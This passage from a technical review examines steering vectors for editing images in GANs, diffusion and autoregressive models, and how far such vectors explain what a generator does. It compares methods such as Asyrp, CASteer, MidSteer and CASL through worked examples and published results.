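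In other cases projection doesn't help. If two attributes have the same direction, projection removes the whole vector. In StyleGAN's W, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* found an age vector that added eyeglasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses vector, so projection hardly changed it. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, also notes that some attributes remain entangled in W. Projection also protects only those attributes for which someone has found a vector. When Shen and colleagues changed a face's gender while holding age and eyeglasses fixed, the hair in one picture blended into the background.

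Doubinsky and colleagues address the problem earlier, by balancing the examples. With four yes-or-no attributes there are 16 combinations, such as "young woman with eyeglasses, not smiling". They generated a million PGGAN faces and chose 1,000 of them, with roughly equal numbers of each combination, then computed the difference of means. On balanced examples, this caused fewer side effects than an SVM. The table shows how the eyeglasses vector changed three scores:

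| Method | Eyeglasses | More male | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced examples | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Unbalanced examples, then projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced examples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Projection cut the side effects but reduced the intended effect by almost a third. For each unit of change in the eyeglasses score, the gender score changed by 0.87 originally, 0.37 after projection and 0.22 with balanced examples. For the age vector, projection and balancing worked about equally well.

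Balancing requires enough examples of rare combinations. When Doubinsky and colleagues increased the sample to 10,000, they ran out of examples of some combinations and the side effects grew. Balancing made little difference in W at full resolution, where the ordinary vectors already had few side effects. The researchers acknowledge that a biased classifier could affect both their labels and their scores.

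Some recent systems do not use fixed directions. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) argues that overlapping directions cause unwanted changes, and it replaces the directions with a network that computes a new latent representation for each edit.

### Editing real photographs

A GAN can edit a real photograph only after someone finds a latent representation that reproduces it, a step called inversion. Shen and colleagues compared the two usual methods. Searching for the representation preserved the person's identity and facial details better than using an encoder, but it took about three minutes per image, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the encoder. Both did poorly with PGGAN, which tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones before any editing.

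The choice of latent space involves a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and natural-looking edits. Wu and colleagues searched for representations of the same photographs in W, W+ and S. S gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least natural edits, and the opposite was true of W.

The search has more freedom in S and W+ than in W. S has slightly fewer numbers than W+, but one list in W+ often controls two sets of channels, which a search in S can set independently. This freedom helps match the photograph's details, but it also allows combinations of values that never occurred in training. If the search produces such a combination, the steering vector starts from a point where the generator's behaviour is unpredictable.

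In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) show that two latent representations can produce nearly the same picture but respond differently to steering. They generated a car from a point in W, then inverted the picture without restricting the resulting representation to W. The two cars looked alike, but edits that worked on the original warped the inverted one.

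They then trained two encoders. One aimed only for an accurate reconstruction, while the other also had to stay close to W. The second encoder produces one list of 512 numbers plus small adjustments for each layer, and its training penalises large adjustments. A discriminator also checks that each list resembles those StyleGAN produces. Here are the results for faces:

| Measure | Accurate encoder | Encoder close to W |
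|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (perceptual distance) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Share of people who found its reconstructions more realistic | 43.67% | 56.33% |
| Share of people who found its edits more realistic | 14.33% | 85.67% |
| FID of the edits (lower is better) | 62.46 | 81.08 |
| SWD of the edits (lower is better) | 48.75 | 43.63 |

The 87 participants strongly preferred edits from the encoder close to W, and the results for cars and horses were similar. However, this encoder loses more detail. In one picture of a white horse, it lost the saddle but gave the horse a realistic head, while the accurate encoder kept the saddle but made the head unrealistic.

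FID and SWD are automatic measures that compare the overall statistics of two sets of images. On the face edits, they give conflicting results, and FID also conflicts with the participants' judgments. Tov and colleagues explain that a change in content can worsen such scores even when the images still look realistic. If an encoder added a convincing beard to every man, each picture would look real, but the statistics of the set would change. Participants in the user study judged only which picture looked more realistic, so the study doesn't show whether the edits changed the right attribute by the right amount.

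Tov and colleagues also propose a consistency test. They encode a photograph, steer it and decode it, then encode the result and steer back by the same amount. A perfect encoder would return the original latent representation, so the distance from the original measures the error.

As a compromise, Wu and colleagues start with an encoder and refine its output with a short search in S, using 50 steps instead of a few thousand. This removed most of the encoder's blur-like compression artifacts and still allowed clean edits, probably because the short search stays close to its starting point.

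### Steering by hand

Many interfaces give each direction a slider. Li and colleagues describe several, including GANSlider and GANzilla. GANSlider offers sliders for principal components and previews their effects, while GANzilla lets users find directions by repeatedly selecting examples. Sliders suit users who already know which attribute they want to change. Later systems also provide sliders for directions in a diffusion model's text embeddings.

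Li and colleagues' interface, PolyGandr, is for users who don't yet know what they want or can't describe it. For faces, it shows a map of 20,000 generated images, with similar ones close together. The user places three markers on the map: one for the starting face and one for each side of the contrast, such as old and young. Each marker stands for a weighted average of the images around it. The contrast gives the direction, and a slider sets the step size. The interface displays the series of faces from α = −1 to α = 1, so the user can see where an edit begins to fail.

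Li and colleagues' age direction worked on a male and a female face, except that the woman began to look like a man when the direction was applied most strongly. To fix this, they adjusted the mix of young faces on the negative side of the contrast until the woman still looked female when aged. This is a way to balance the contrast by hand, without a classifier or a gender vector. But they judged the result by eye on one face, so the new direction could have side effects on others.

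They also tried the interface on chairs generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Averaging the latent representations of several chairs gave blurry pictures, so they added noise to the average and denoised it again. A series of steered chairs took several seconds to display, while StyleGAN2 faces appeared in near real time.

The only user study was a 40-minute session with one engineer, an expert in kirigami structures, which unfold from cut sheets. The map showed 20,000 four-sided shapes, and a geometric program calculated the cuts needed to build a structure from each one. The study didn't involve a learned generative model.

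The engineer used the map to try very different shapes quickly, without adjusting one corner at a time. A flat map was easier to understand at first, and a three-dimensional one became useful later. But to refine a promising shape, the engineer preferred to move its corners directly rather than mix it with similar shapes. When a change made the structure impossible to build, the interface showed the problem but gave little help, so the engineer had to fix it by trial and error. The engineer suggested showing the nearest workable designs and the changes that would lead to them.

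The session supports using a map for exploration and more direct controls for refinement, at least for this expert and task. It didn't measure how well people can control an image model with steering vectors. A test of that would give users a target picture and measure how closely they match it, how long they take and what else they change.

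## Steering vectors in diffusion and autoregressive image models

In a GAN or an autoencoder, adding αv once is enough to steer the image. A diffusion model computes new activations at every denoising step, so steering it requires choosing where to add a vector and at which steps. Researchers have tried adding vectors to the bottleneck of the U-Net, the outputs of attention layers, the encoded prompt and the features of sparse autoencoders.

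### Why one addition usually isn't enough

The simplest places to add a steering vector once are the starting noise and the final compressed image, but changing the noise has unpredictable effects, and changing the compressed image mainly alters simple attributes such as colour. Activations inside the denoising network are more closely tied to what the picture shows, but changing them at only one step normally has little effect.

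The arithmetic of DDIM, a common deterministic sampling method, shows why. At step t, the network predicts the noise ε in the current latent representation x_t. The sampler uses this prediction twice, once to estimate the clean image and once to put some of the noise back:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε) / √a_t + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε

Here a_t rises from almost 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Suppose a_t is 0.50, a_{t−1} is 0.52, and steering raises one number in ε by 1. The first term falls by 0.72 and the second rises by 0.69, so the corresponding number in the next latent representation falls by only 0.03.

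Most methods therefore steer at many steps, and often in several layers:

h′_{l,t} = h_{l,t} + αv_{l,t}

where h_{l,t} is the activation in layer l at step t. With 16 layers and 50 steps, one attribute can have 800 steering vectors. The activations also form a grid, with a separate list of numbers for each position in the picture, and most methods add the same vector at every position.

### The U-Net bottleneck

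H-space is the set of activations at the narrowest point of the U-Net. Asyrp learns a shift Δh_t for these activations. It applies the shift only when estimating the clean image, and adds the noise back using the unsteered prediction. In the DDIM example, this changes the next latent representation by 0.72. Applying the shift in both steps would change it by only 0.03, because the two effects would nearly cancel. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes Asyrp and builds on it.

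The training resembles gradient descent through a decoder. The diffusion model stays frozen, and CLIP measures whether the change in the picture matches the change between two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face". A second loss term penalises pixel changes, which makes the shift less likely to replace the whole picture.

Asyrp edits can have side effects. When He and colleagues varied the strength of Asyrp's smile edit from −2 to 2, the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender changed as well. They used a face recognition network to score how well identity was preserved in 32 photographs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Encoding and reconstructing the photographs without an edit gave 0.943, while adding a smile with Asyrp gave 0.238. They suggest that the learned direction mixes several attributes, whose effects are hard to see in small edits but obvious in large ones.

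### Finding the layers that settle an attribute

Asyrp uses the bottleneck for every attribute. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, instead test which layers to steer. They study attributes that the prompt leaves open, such as the apparent gender and age of the person generated from "a photo of a person".

Their method has four steps:

1. Generate many pictures from prompts that leave the attribute open, saving the activations of each layer at each denoising step. Average each activation over the positions in the picture.
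2. Label the finished pictures with a classifier, for example as men or women.
3. For each layer and step, fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Select the layers with the most accurate predictions. The regression's weights, scaled to length 1, are the steering vectors for those layers.

Zaleska and colleagues compared cross-attention layers, which bring information from the prompt into the picture, with self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender was easier to predict after self-attention, especially near the middle of the network. The researchers suggest that self-attention combines random cues from the starting noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

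They then steered both kinds of layer in the same blocks. The table shows how far the mix of people in the pictures is from an even mix, so lower is better.

| Where the vector acts | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

For a single prompt, a gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. The balance depends on the researchers choosing a direction, such as "man" or "woman", at random for each batch of pictures, so the score mostly reflects how reliably the vectors move the attribute in the chosen direction.

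For gender, the cross-attention vectors don't seem to have done worse simply because they were too weak. Steering after cross-attention changed the pictures almost as much as steering after self-attention (similarity to the originals was 0.863 and 0.856, respectively), but it affected gender much less.

The new method compares less favourably with other methods than the abstract's claim of superior debiasing suggests. DiffLens, which steers sparse autoencoder features at the bottleneck, scored 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age (lower is better), compared with 0.087 and 0.133 for the new method. The new method beat DiffLens on race, 0.266 to 0.401, but two other methods scored below 0.2. The new method's clearest advantage over DiffLens is that its pictures matched the prompts slightly better for all three attributes.

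The main gender result also seems to come from vectors fitted on prompts that name the gender, because all four of its published scores match those of a version fitted that way. Vectors from open prompts did about as well, scoring 0.089, and changed the pictures less.

According to its supplement, *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* divides each activation dimension by its standard deviation before fitting the regression, then divides the learned weights by the same standard deviations to convert them back. This is correct for predicting the attribute, but it gives large components to dimensions that vary little. Suppose two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and both have weights of 1 in the standardised space. The conversion gives (0.1, 10), whereas a step of one standard deviation in each dimension would be (10, 0.1). This is again the difference between a classifier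 normal and a difference of means. Comparing the two in the selected layers would show whether it matters here.

Steering starts only after the first 15 steps because earlier predictions are less accurate and starting later preserves more of the picture's structure. Separate vectors for each step may be unnecessary, because a single vector based on five steps gave nearly the same gender balance, 0.08, with a tenth of the computation.

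### Selected layers against random ones

Zaleska and colleagues tested the choice of layers on SDXL, a larger model with 70 self-attention layers. They gave it the prompt "a photo of the USA president" and steered 100 pictures towards Barack Obama.

| Layers steered | Pictures of Obama | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most predictive | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
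| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

The watermelon experiment lacked this kind of control. Steering the selected layers worked much better than steering random ones, but it also changed the pictures more, so a stronger vector in the random layers might have narrowed the gap. The prompt also produces Obama some of the time without steering, so the 51% figure overstates the effect of steering.

The method also worked on FLUX, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98% in one direction and the share of men from 39% to 95% in the other.

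### Averaged attention outputs

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Ma et al., 2025) needs no classifier or training. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in one concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". The method generates an image from each prompt and saves the output of every cross-attention layer at every step. For each layer and step, it averages the outputs over positions and prompts, then subtracts the mean for prompts without the concept from the mean for prompts with it.

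To add a concept, they add αv at every position and rescale the result to its original length. Removing one is harder, because some parts of a picture contain more of it than others. They use the dot product of the vector and the activation to estimate how much is present:

h′ = h − β(v · h)v

Suppose v is (1, 0) and two positions have the activations (3, 4) and (0.5, 4). Subtracting 3v from both gives (0, 4) and (−2.5, 4), which removes the concept from the first position but overshoots in the second. The formula with β = 1 gives (0, 4) at both positions. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which gives (−3, 4) and (−0.5, 4) and so replaces the concept with its opposite.

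Most of the measurements test how well steering removes a concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers tested whether steering could block nudity on five sets of prompts, most of them designed to get around safeguards. The share of attempts that produced nudity fell from 83.1% to 2.5% on one set, but only from 95.7% to 58.1% on another. Removing the cartoon dog Snoopy lowered the images' match score with "Snoopy" from 78.5 to 49.0, while the score for pictures of Mickey Mouse fell only from 74.7 to 71.9.

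The evidence for adding and switching concepts consists of example pictures. In one series, increasing the strength of an "angry" vector made a man look angrier, and a negative strength made him look happy. The prompt asked only for a portrait, so steering after cross-attention can change attributes that the prompt doesn't specify, though self-attention may still be a better place to make such changes.

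The choice of layers also mattered in SDXL. Steering a single layer was not enough and steering all of them could drastically change the layout, but steering the second half of the U-Net gave a good balance. Steering the MLPs, the small feed-forward networks between attention layers, produced meaningless pictures. Vectors from a one-step version of SDXL also worked at every step of the ordinary version, which is another sign that one vector per layer can be enough.

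### Why removal is a projection and switching a reflection

CASteer's formula began as a heuristic. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, it is the best formula of its kind, meaning that it removes any linear relationship between the activations and the concept while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

Suppose the activations X have mean zero, variance 1 in each dimension and no correlations between dimensions. Let C be 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share of pictures with the concept. The covariance between X and C is then p(1 − p)s, where s is the mean of X for pictures with the concept minus the mean for the others. If the transformation multiplies X by a matrix A, the new covariance is p(1 − p)As.

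- Removing the concept requires As = 0, so A − I must turn s into −s. The smallest table that does this is −ssᵀ/‖s‖². With s scaled to length 1, the result is h − (s · h)s, a projection.
- Switching the concept with its opposite requires As = −s, so A − I must turn s into −2s. The result is h − 2(s · h)s, a reflection, which is CASteer's formula with β = 2.

Real activations have correlations and unequal variances. In that case, the same argument leads to an existing method called LEACE, which for one concept comes to

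h′ = h − β · (w · h / w · s) · s, with w = Σ⁻¹s

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and h is measured from their average. The vector w is the classifier normal. The formula therefore uses the classifier to measure the concept and the difference of means to change it, which are the jobs that each is suited to.

In the two-number melon example, the difference of means was (3, 0) and the classifier normal pointed along (1, 2). For a rotten melon at (2.1, −0.3), suppose the lighting contributes (0.6, −0.3). Plain reflection gives (−2.1, −0.3), which also reverses the lighting's contribution to the first number. The formula with β = 2 gives (−0.9, −0.3), a typical fresh melon in the same light.

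Reflection has another drawback, because it works in both directions. A vector that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. MidSteer removes this symmetry by requiring only that the activations relate to "horse" after the change as they related to "motorcycle" before it. If c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activations with the two concepts, the solution is

h′ = h + r(h) · (c₂ − c₁), with r(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹h / c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁

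The factor r(h) measures how much "horse" the activation contains. When r(h) is near zero, as it should be for most motorcycles, the activation hardly changes.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on SDXL. The first two columns of numbers show how well the pictures match the word "motorcycle". The last two give FID, which measures how far steering changed pictures that should have stayed the same, so lower is better.

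| Method | Match, horse prompts | Match, motorcycle prompts | Change to motorcycles | Change to cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| CASteer | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE with β = 2 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods replaced horses about equally well, but only MidSteer left the motorcycles unchanged. Most of the improvement for cows comes from accounting for correlations, since LEACE did almost as well as MidSteer. This requires a much larger sample. The researchers estimated Σ from 50,000 examples and each concept's covariance from 1,000.

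The results are more mixed for an abstract switch, from violence to peace. At its highest strength, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, compared with 20.8 for plain steering. Plain steering changed the pictures less and had the higher peace score (96.5, against 94.0 for MidSteer), although the paper reports MidSteer's as the highest. The proof doesn't show which method is better in such cases, because it is about minimising the change to the activations, not to the picture.

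### Steering the prompt instead of the network

Steering text embeddings avoids having to choose which denoising steps to steer, because the model encodes the prompt once and uses the result throughout. Ekin and Gandelsman use this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The text encoder turns each prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The researchers average only the vectors for the words that differ, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1.

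Basing a steering vector only on the words that name the attribute reduces side effects. When most of the prompts about age described old men and young women, a vector based on whole prompts changed gender along with age. Using balanced prompts and only the words "old" and "young" separated age from gender more cleanly.

Another language model chooses which words of a new prompt to steer. To add a smile to "a man", it selects "man", but in "a sad man" it selects "sad". The choice has a large effect on the results with FLUX:

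| Words steered | Success of the edit | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Selected words | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All words | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Steering every word made the edit slightly more successful but changed the picture much more.

The method also searches for a useful range of strengths. It starts with four strengths, generates a picture for each and measures the perceptual distance between neighbours. It then shifts the strengths to even out the distances, adding another where a gap is too large. Finally, it discards strengths that change the picture too little or too much. The distance from the original must be between 0.05 and 0.15 for a local edit such as a smile, and between 0.15 and 0.30 for a change of season or style. The search generates about 14 pictures and takes 26 seconds per prompt.

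On FLUX, the method had a success score of 0.38, close to the 0.36 of Flux Slider, which requires training for each attribute. On Qwen-Image-Edit, a model built for editing, it scored 0.63. SliderEdit, a trained method, scored 0.75 on a different editing model, so the difference could come from either the method or the model.

SAEdit, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in text embeddings, scored only 0.18. This weakens the earlier example of two effective but almost perpendicular vectors for the same attribute. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime", about as small as for unrelated vectors. Ekin and Gandelsman report that SAEdit often fails to change style, so its "anime" vector may barely work. The "smile" result is better evidence because SAEdit can handle local changes, but it covers only one attribute.

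Steering the prompt can't add abilities that the image model lacks. When prompted for a hand with six fingers, the model still drew five, and no vector between the two prompts could change that.

### Sparse autoencoder features in FLUX

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features. Each feature has its own vector, and adding that vector to an activation should make what the feature represents appear in the image.

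In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX that can generate an image in one step. The autoencoder for their main layer had about 64,000 features, at most 64 of which could be active at once. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in FLUX's activations, and at first more than 99% of the features never became active. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of inactive features to less than 30%.

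The researchers steered the model by adding one feature's vector to the activations in a chosen area of the picture. The effect often matched the pictures that naturally activated the feature most, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. Adding an anime-style feature, for example, changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. The researchers give examples but no success rates, so it's unclear how common these limits are.

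Steering at all seven steps caused visible artefacts, so the researchers stopped steering after five. This may be because they trained the autoencoder mostly on one-step generations, which start from pure noise. The autoencoder's dictionary may not fit activations from later steps, which come from partly finished pictures.

Zaleska and colleagues left out the early steps instead of the late ones. The best steps for steering may depend on the attribute. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from activations partway through generation. At step 6 of 28, it answered questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well. Its answers about colours, textures, clothing and hair improved much more by step 21. Low accuracy at step 6 could also mean that the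 language model couldn't extract information that was present.

### Ranking sparse features with CASL

The sparse autoencoder of He and colleagues has 65,536 features for the U-Net's bottleneck, so it needs a ranking even more than an autoencoder with 1,000 latent dimensions does. For each attribute, they train a linear map that turns the active features into a shift of the activations, using 1,000 photographs and the same kind of CLIP loss as Asyrp. They rank the features by the absolute size of their weights in this map, keep the top k and set the rest to zero.

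This still ranks features by weight magnitude, but the loss rewards weights that change the picture in the right way. The problem of units remains, because a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation.

He and colleagues steered with only the top feature and added the shift just once during sampling, so one well-chosen addition can work in a diffusion model after all. They scored the edits by dividing the change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes:

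| Attribute | CASL, one feature | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 |

CASL scored best every time, but each score is an average over just 32 pictures, and scores varied a lot between pictures. Except for smiling, its leads are small enough to be due to chance.

Using more features made smile classification more accurate but steering edits less precise. The classifier's accuracy rose from 67.1% with only the top feature to 99.3% with 16 features. A ranking can therefore include many features that help to recognise a smile but few that add one precisely.

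The paper's text gives an accuracy above 93% for every attribute using 16 features, but its results show 81.8% for big noses and 85.5% for youth. For these two attributes, either the ranking missed useful features or the information is spread over more than 16 features.

### Ranking parts of the network by their effect

Yamamoto and colleagues rank parts of the network instead of features. They divide most of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into 1,375 components, mainly attention heads and MLPs. To find the components that matter for an attribute, they generate two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differ only in that attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. Their language model then answers a question about the door from the activations at step 6. The score of component c is

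(o_c − o′_c) · g_c

where o_c and o′_c are its outputs for the two prompts and g_c measures how strongly the language model's answer responds to that output. Like the remedy for magnitude ranking, this multiplies the size of a change by the sensitivity to it, so the units cancel.

The score measures an effect on the language model's answer, and the researchers checked separately whether that effect carries over to the picture. While generating the red door, they replaced the outputs of the top components with those from the blue door at every step. They counted a swap as successful if the finished picture had the second prompt's attribute and was still coherent.

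| Components swapped | Top-ranked | Ranked with a vision model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 38.8% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86.3% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The middle column uses the same kind of score, but with a model that takes a decoded preview of the picture as input instead of the activations. Each percentage is an average over 80 pictures and five attributes.

Eight of the 1,375 components were enough to change the attribute about two thirds of the time, while random sets of the same kinds of component rarely changed it. The random sets excluded the 64 highest-ranked components, which makes them a somewhat weak baseline. They also don't show whether the top components are specific to the attribute. MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, ranked high for every attribute, so swapping them might change almost anything. Separating attribute-specific components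 from generally important ones requires comparing the top components for different attributes.

Swapping also differs slightly from steering, because a swap inserts outputs computed for one picture, while a steering vector has to work for many. Yamamoto and colleagues also steered only the top-ranked components and report that this was effective. They take this as evidence that the ranking finds components important for particular attributes as well as those important for image generation in general.

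### Token arithmetic in autoregressive models

Autoregressive image models pose a different problem because they build a picture from discrete codes, or image tokens. Each code is an entry in a fixed, arbitrarily numbered list, so adding 3 to code 120 has no useful meaning. Arithmetic therefore has to use the vectors that the codes stand for, or the activations from which the network predicts the codes.

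Adding a steering vector to a code's vector usually gives a vector that isn't in the list. If the model then replaces it with the nearest entry, the effect changes in jumps. Suppose three codes stand for brightness values of 0, 4 and 10, and we steer a patch with a value of 4 to be brighter. Adding 2 gives 6, which the model replaces with 4, so the patch doesn't change. Adding 3.5 gives 7.5, which the model replaces with 10. Gradually increasing the steering strength would therefore have no effect at first, then change many patches at once.

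Steering the activations h that predict the next code is more gradual. If the network's last layer gives code k the score u_k · h, adding αv to h changes that score by αu_k · v. Suppose a patch of melon can be either clean rind or mould, and rind scores 2 higher. The chance of mould is then about 12%. Steering that raises the mould score by 1 increases the chance to 27%, and raising it by 3 increases it to 73%, but the picture changes only when the model selects a different code.

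Each selected code also influences the codes that follow. A little mould near the start can make more mould likely later, even if steering stops. Steering at every position may spread the mould to the background. A strength that works for one patch can therefore be too high for a whole picture.

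## What a steering vector explains

A steering vector can be a good editing tool even if nobody knows why it works. González Mora and colleagues also present their vectors as an explanation of how the autoencoder produces rot. Whether a vector can support such a claim depends on what the vector is meant to explain.

### The generator, another model or the world

A vector that makes melons look rotten might help to explain any of three things:

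- how the generator draws rot, for example which latent dimensions the decoder uses for mould
- what another model responds to, for example which visible features lead a classifier to label a melon "rotten"
- how rot arises in the world, for example why some melons spoil sooner than others

A steering vector provides evidence about the generator, not about the world. The watermelon study's rotten-to-fresh vector also darkened the background. This shows how the vector and the decoder behave, but it doesn't suggest that a dark room keeps melons fresh, because the darkening may come from the training loss or from the light on the day of filming. To find out whether darkness slows decay, someone would have to store some melons in the dark and others in the light.

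A classifier trained on the same video might learn to treat a dark background as a sign of freshness. Darkening the background would then raise the classifier's freshness score without changing the melon. This edit would correctly explain the classifier's behavior but show nothing about fruit.

### From control to explanation

González Mora and colleagues describe their method as a post hoc, global explanation based on perturbations. "Post hoc" means that it works on a model someone has already trained. "Global" means that it concerns the attribute in general and not one picture. The perturbation is the steering vector itself. They use the method to answer their two questions, which come from a published list for explainable AI:

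- What are the consequences of adjusting a parameter? Their answer is that changing dimensions 239 and 922 changes how rotten the melon looks.
- Can anything be done to get a different outcome? Their answer is yes, by adding the values they identified to those dimensions.

Both answers are about control, and the edited pictures support them, at least for this melon. "Global" is harder to justify with a single melon. The larger claim, that the vectors explain how the model constructs rot, needs a further argument. The paper doesn't set it out in steps, but it would have to be something like this:

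1. Adding v changes the attribute.
2. The large components of v are responsible for the change.
3. Therefore, the model represents the attribute in those dimensions.

The main evidence that the large components are responsible is that 20 of them were enough to make a fresh melon look rotten. The researchers conclude that rot "depends on these 20 dimensions", but this result doesn't show that all 20 are necessary, and they can't all be, because a later edit by the same researchers used only two.

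A steering vector can be sufficient to produce an attribute without being necessary for it. Suppose a decoder draws mould with a darkness of 10 times the larger of z₁ and z₂. Fresh melons are at (0, 0) and rotten ones at (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to a fresh melon produces the full amount of mould, so z₁ is sufficient. But setting z₁ to zero in a rotten melon gives (0, 1), and the mould stays just as dark. The same is true of z₂. Anyone who concluded that the model represents mould in z₁ would wrongly expect the melon to look clean without it.

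### Several directions for one attribute

Different vectors can also change the same attribute in visibly different ways. In *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties*, Kocasari, Bag and colleagues (2022) looked for three directions for each of three properties of BigGAN's pictures: how memorable they are, how positive they feel and how attractive they look. Their directions depend on the starting image. They used one network to rate the property during training and penalized directions that gave similar latent representations.

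All three directions for a property changed its rating by similar amounts. For memorability and positive feeling, they produced different background colours and positions. For attractiveness, they also changed the object's size. A researcher who had found only one direction could easily have mistaken its particular changes for the property itself.

These properties are broad, so a picture can gain them in several ways. Rot is narrower, but a melon can still look rotten because of mould, shrinkage or dark patches.

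When Venkatesh and Kurapath extended their test to 50 random perpendicular vectors for each steering vector, the average effect was negligible in seven of ten combinations of trait and model. But they added the random vectors to the steering vector instead of replacing it, so the test doesn't suggest that a random vector would work by itself.

### The right picture by the wrong route

A steering vector can also move z to a place where no real image lies. Suppose a decoder draws mould with a darkness of

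10z₁ + 10 · max(0, z₂ − 3)

and that z₂ is always between 0 and 2 for real melons. The second term is then always zero, and the decoder draws all real mould using z₁. Now take a fresh melon at (0, 1) and add (0, 3). This gives (0, 4) and a darkness of 10, the same as for a real rotten melon at (1, 1). The picture is right, but the decoder produced it by a route it never uses for real melons.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of changing a network's activations often push them outside their natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues call this shift harmless if the later layers ignore it, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways.

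Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. Like the second term above, the pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. In one task, they trained a direction to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she", much as González Mora and colleagues trained their vector through a frozen decoder. When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual units outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful changes relied mainly on those pathways.

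Measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones didn't expose the problem. On the same task, two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the activations in these successes tended to be closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes.

A better test limits each later unit to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. Its score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual units out of range. The score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

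Hidden pathways may be rare in models where nobody has planted them. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on individual units being out of range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range units.

Researchers could adapt the range test to the watermelon decoder. They would record the range of values each hidden unit takes for real frames of rotten melons, keep the units within those ranges while decoding a steered melon, and see whether the rot remains.

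### Reading a model and controlling it

In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, a direction that predicted a property of a fluid flow barely changed the decoded flow. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a similar gap, but another way of changing the activations did work. They trained transformers of the same design to predict what happens next in two small worlds:

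- In Othello, a board game, the model sees a list of moves and predicts the next legal one. Players capture pieces by trapping them, which flips their colour.
- In Rayworld, two discs move in straight lines across a flat area. The model sees each moment as a row of 128 brightness values and predicts the next row.

The researchers first trained probes, small models that read the board or the disc positions from the transformer's activations. They then changed the board or moved a disc in a simulator and tried to make the same change in the transformer, using three editors:

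- Linear steering makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the linear probe the desired reading.
- Gradient steering changes the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe gives the desired reading.
- The inverse map is a network trained to predict the activations from the state of the world. It replaces the activations at one layer completely.

The table shows how well the linear probe reads the state (1 is perfect) and how well each editor changes the prediction. An edit scores +1 if the prediction matches the changed world and −1 if it still matches the original.

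| World | Linear probe | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

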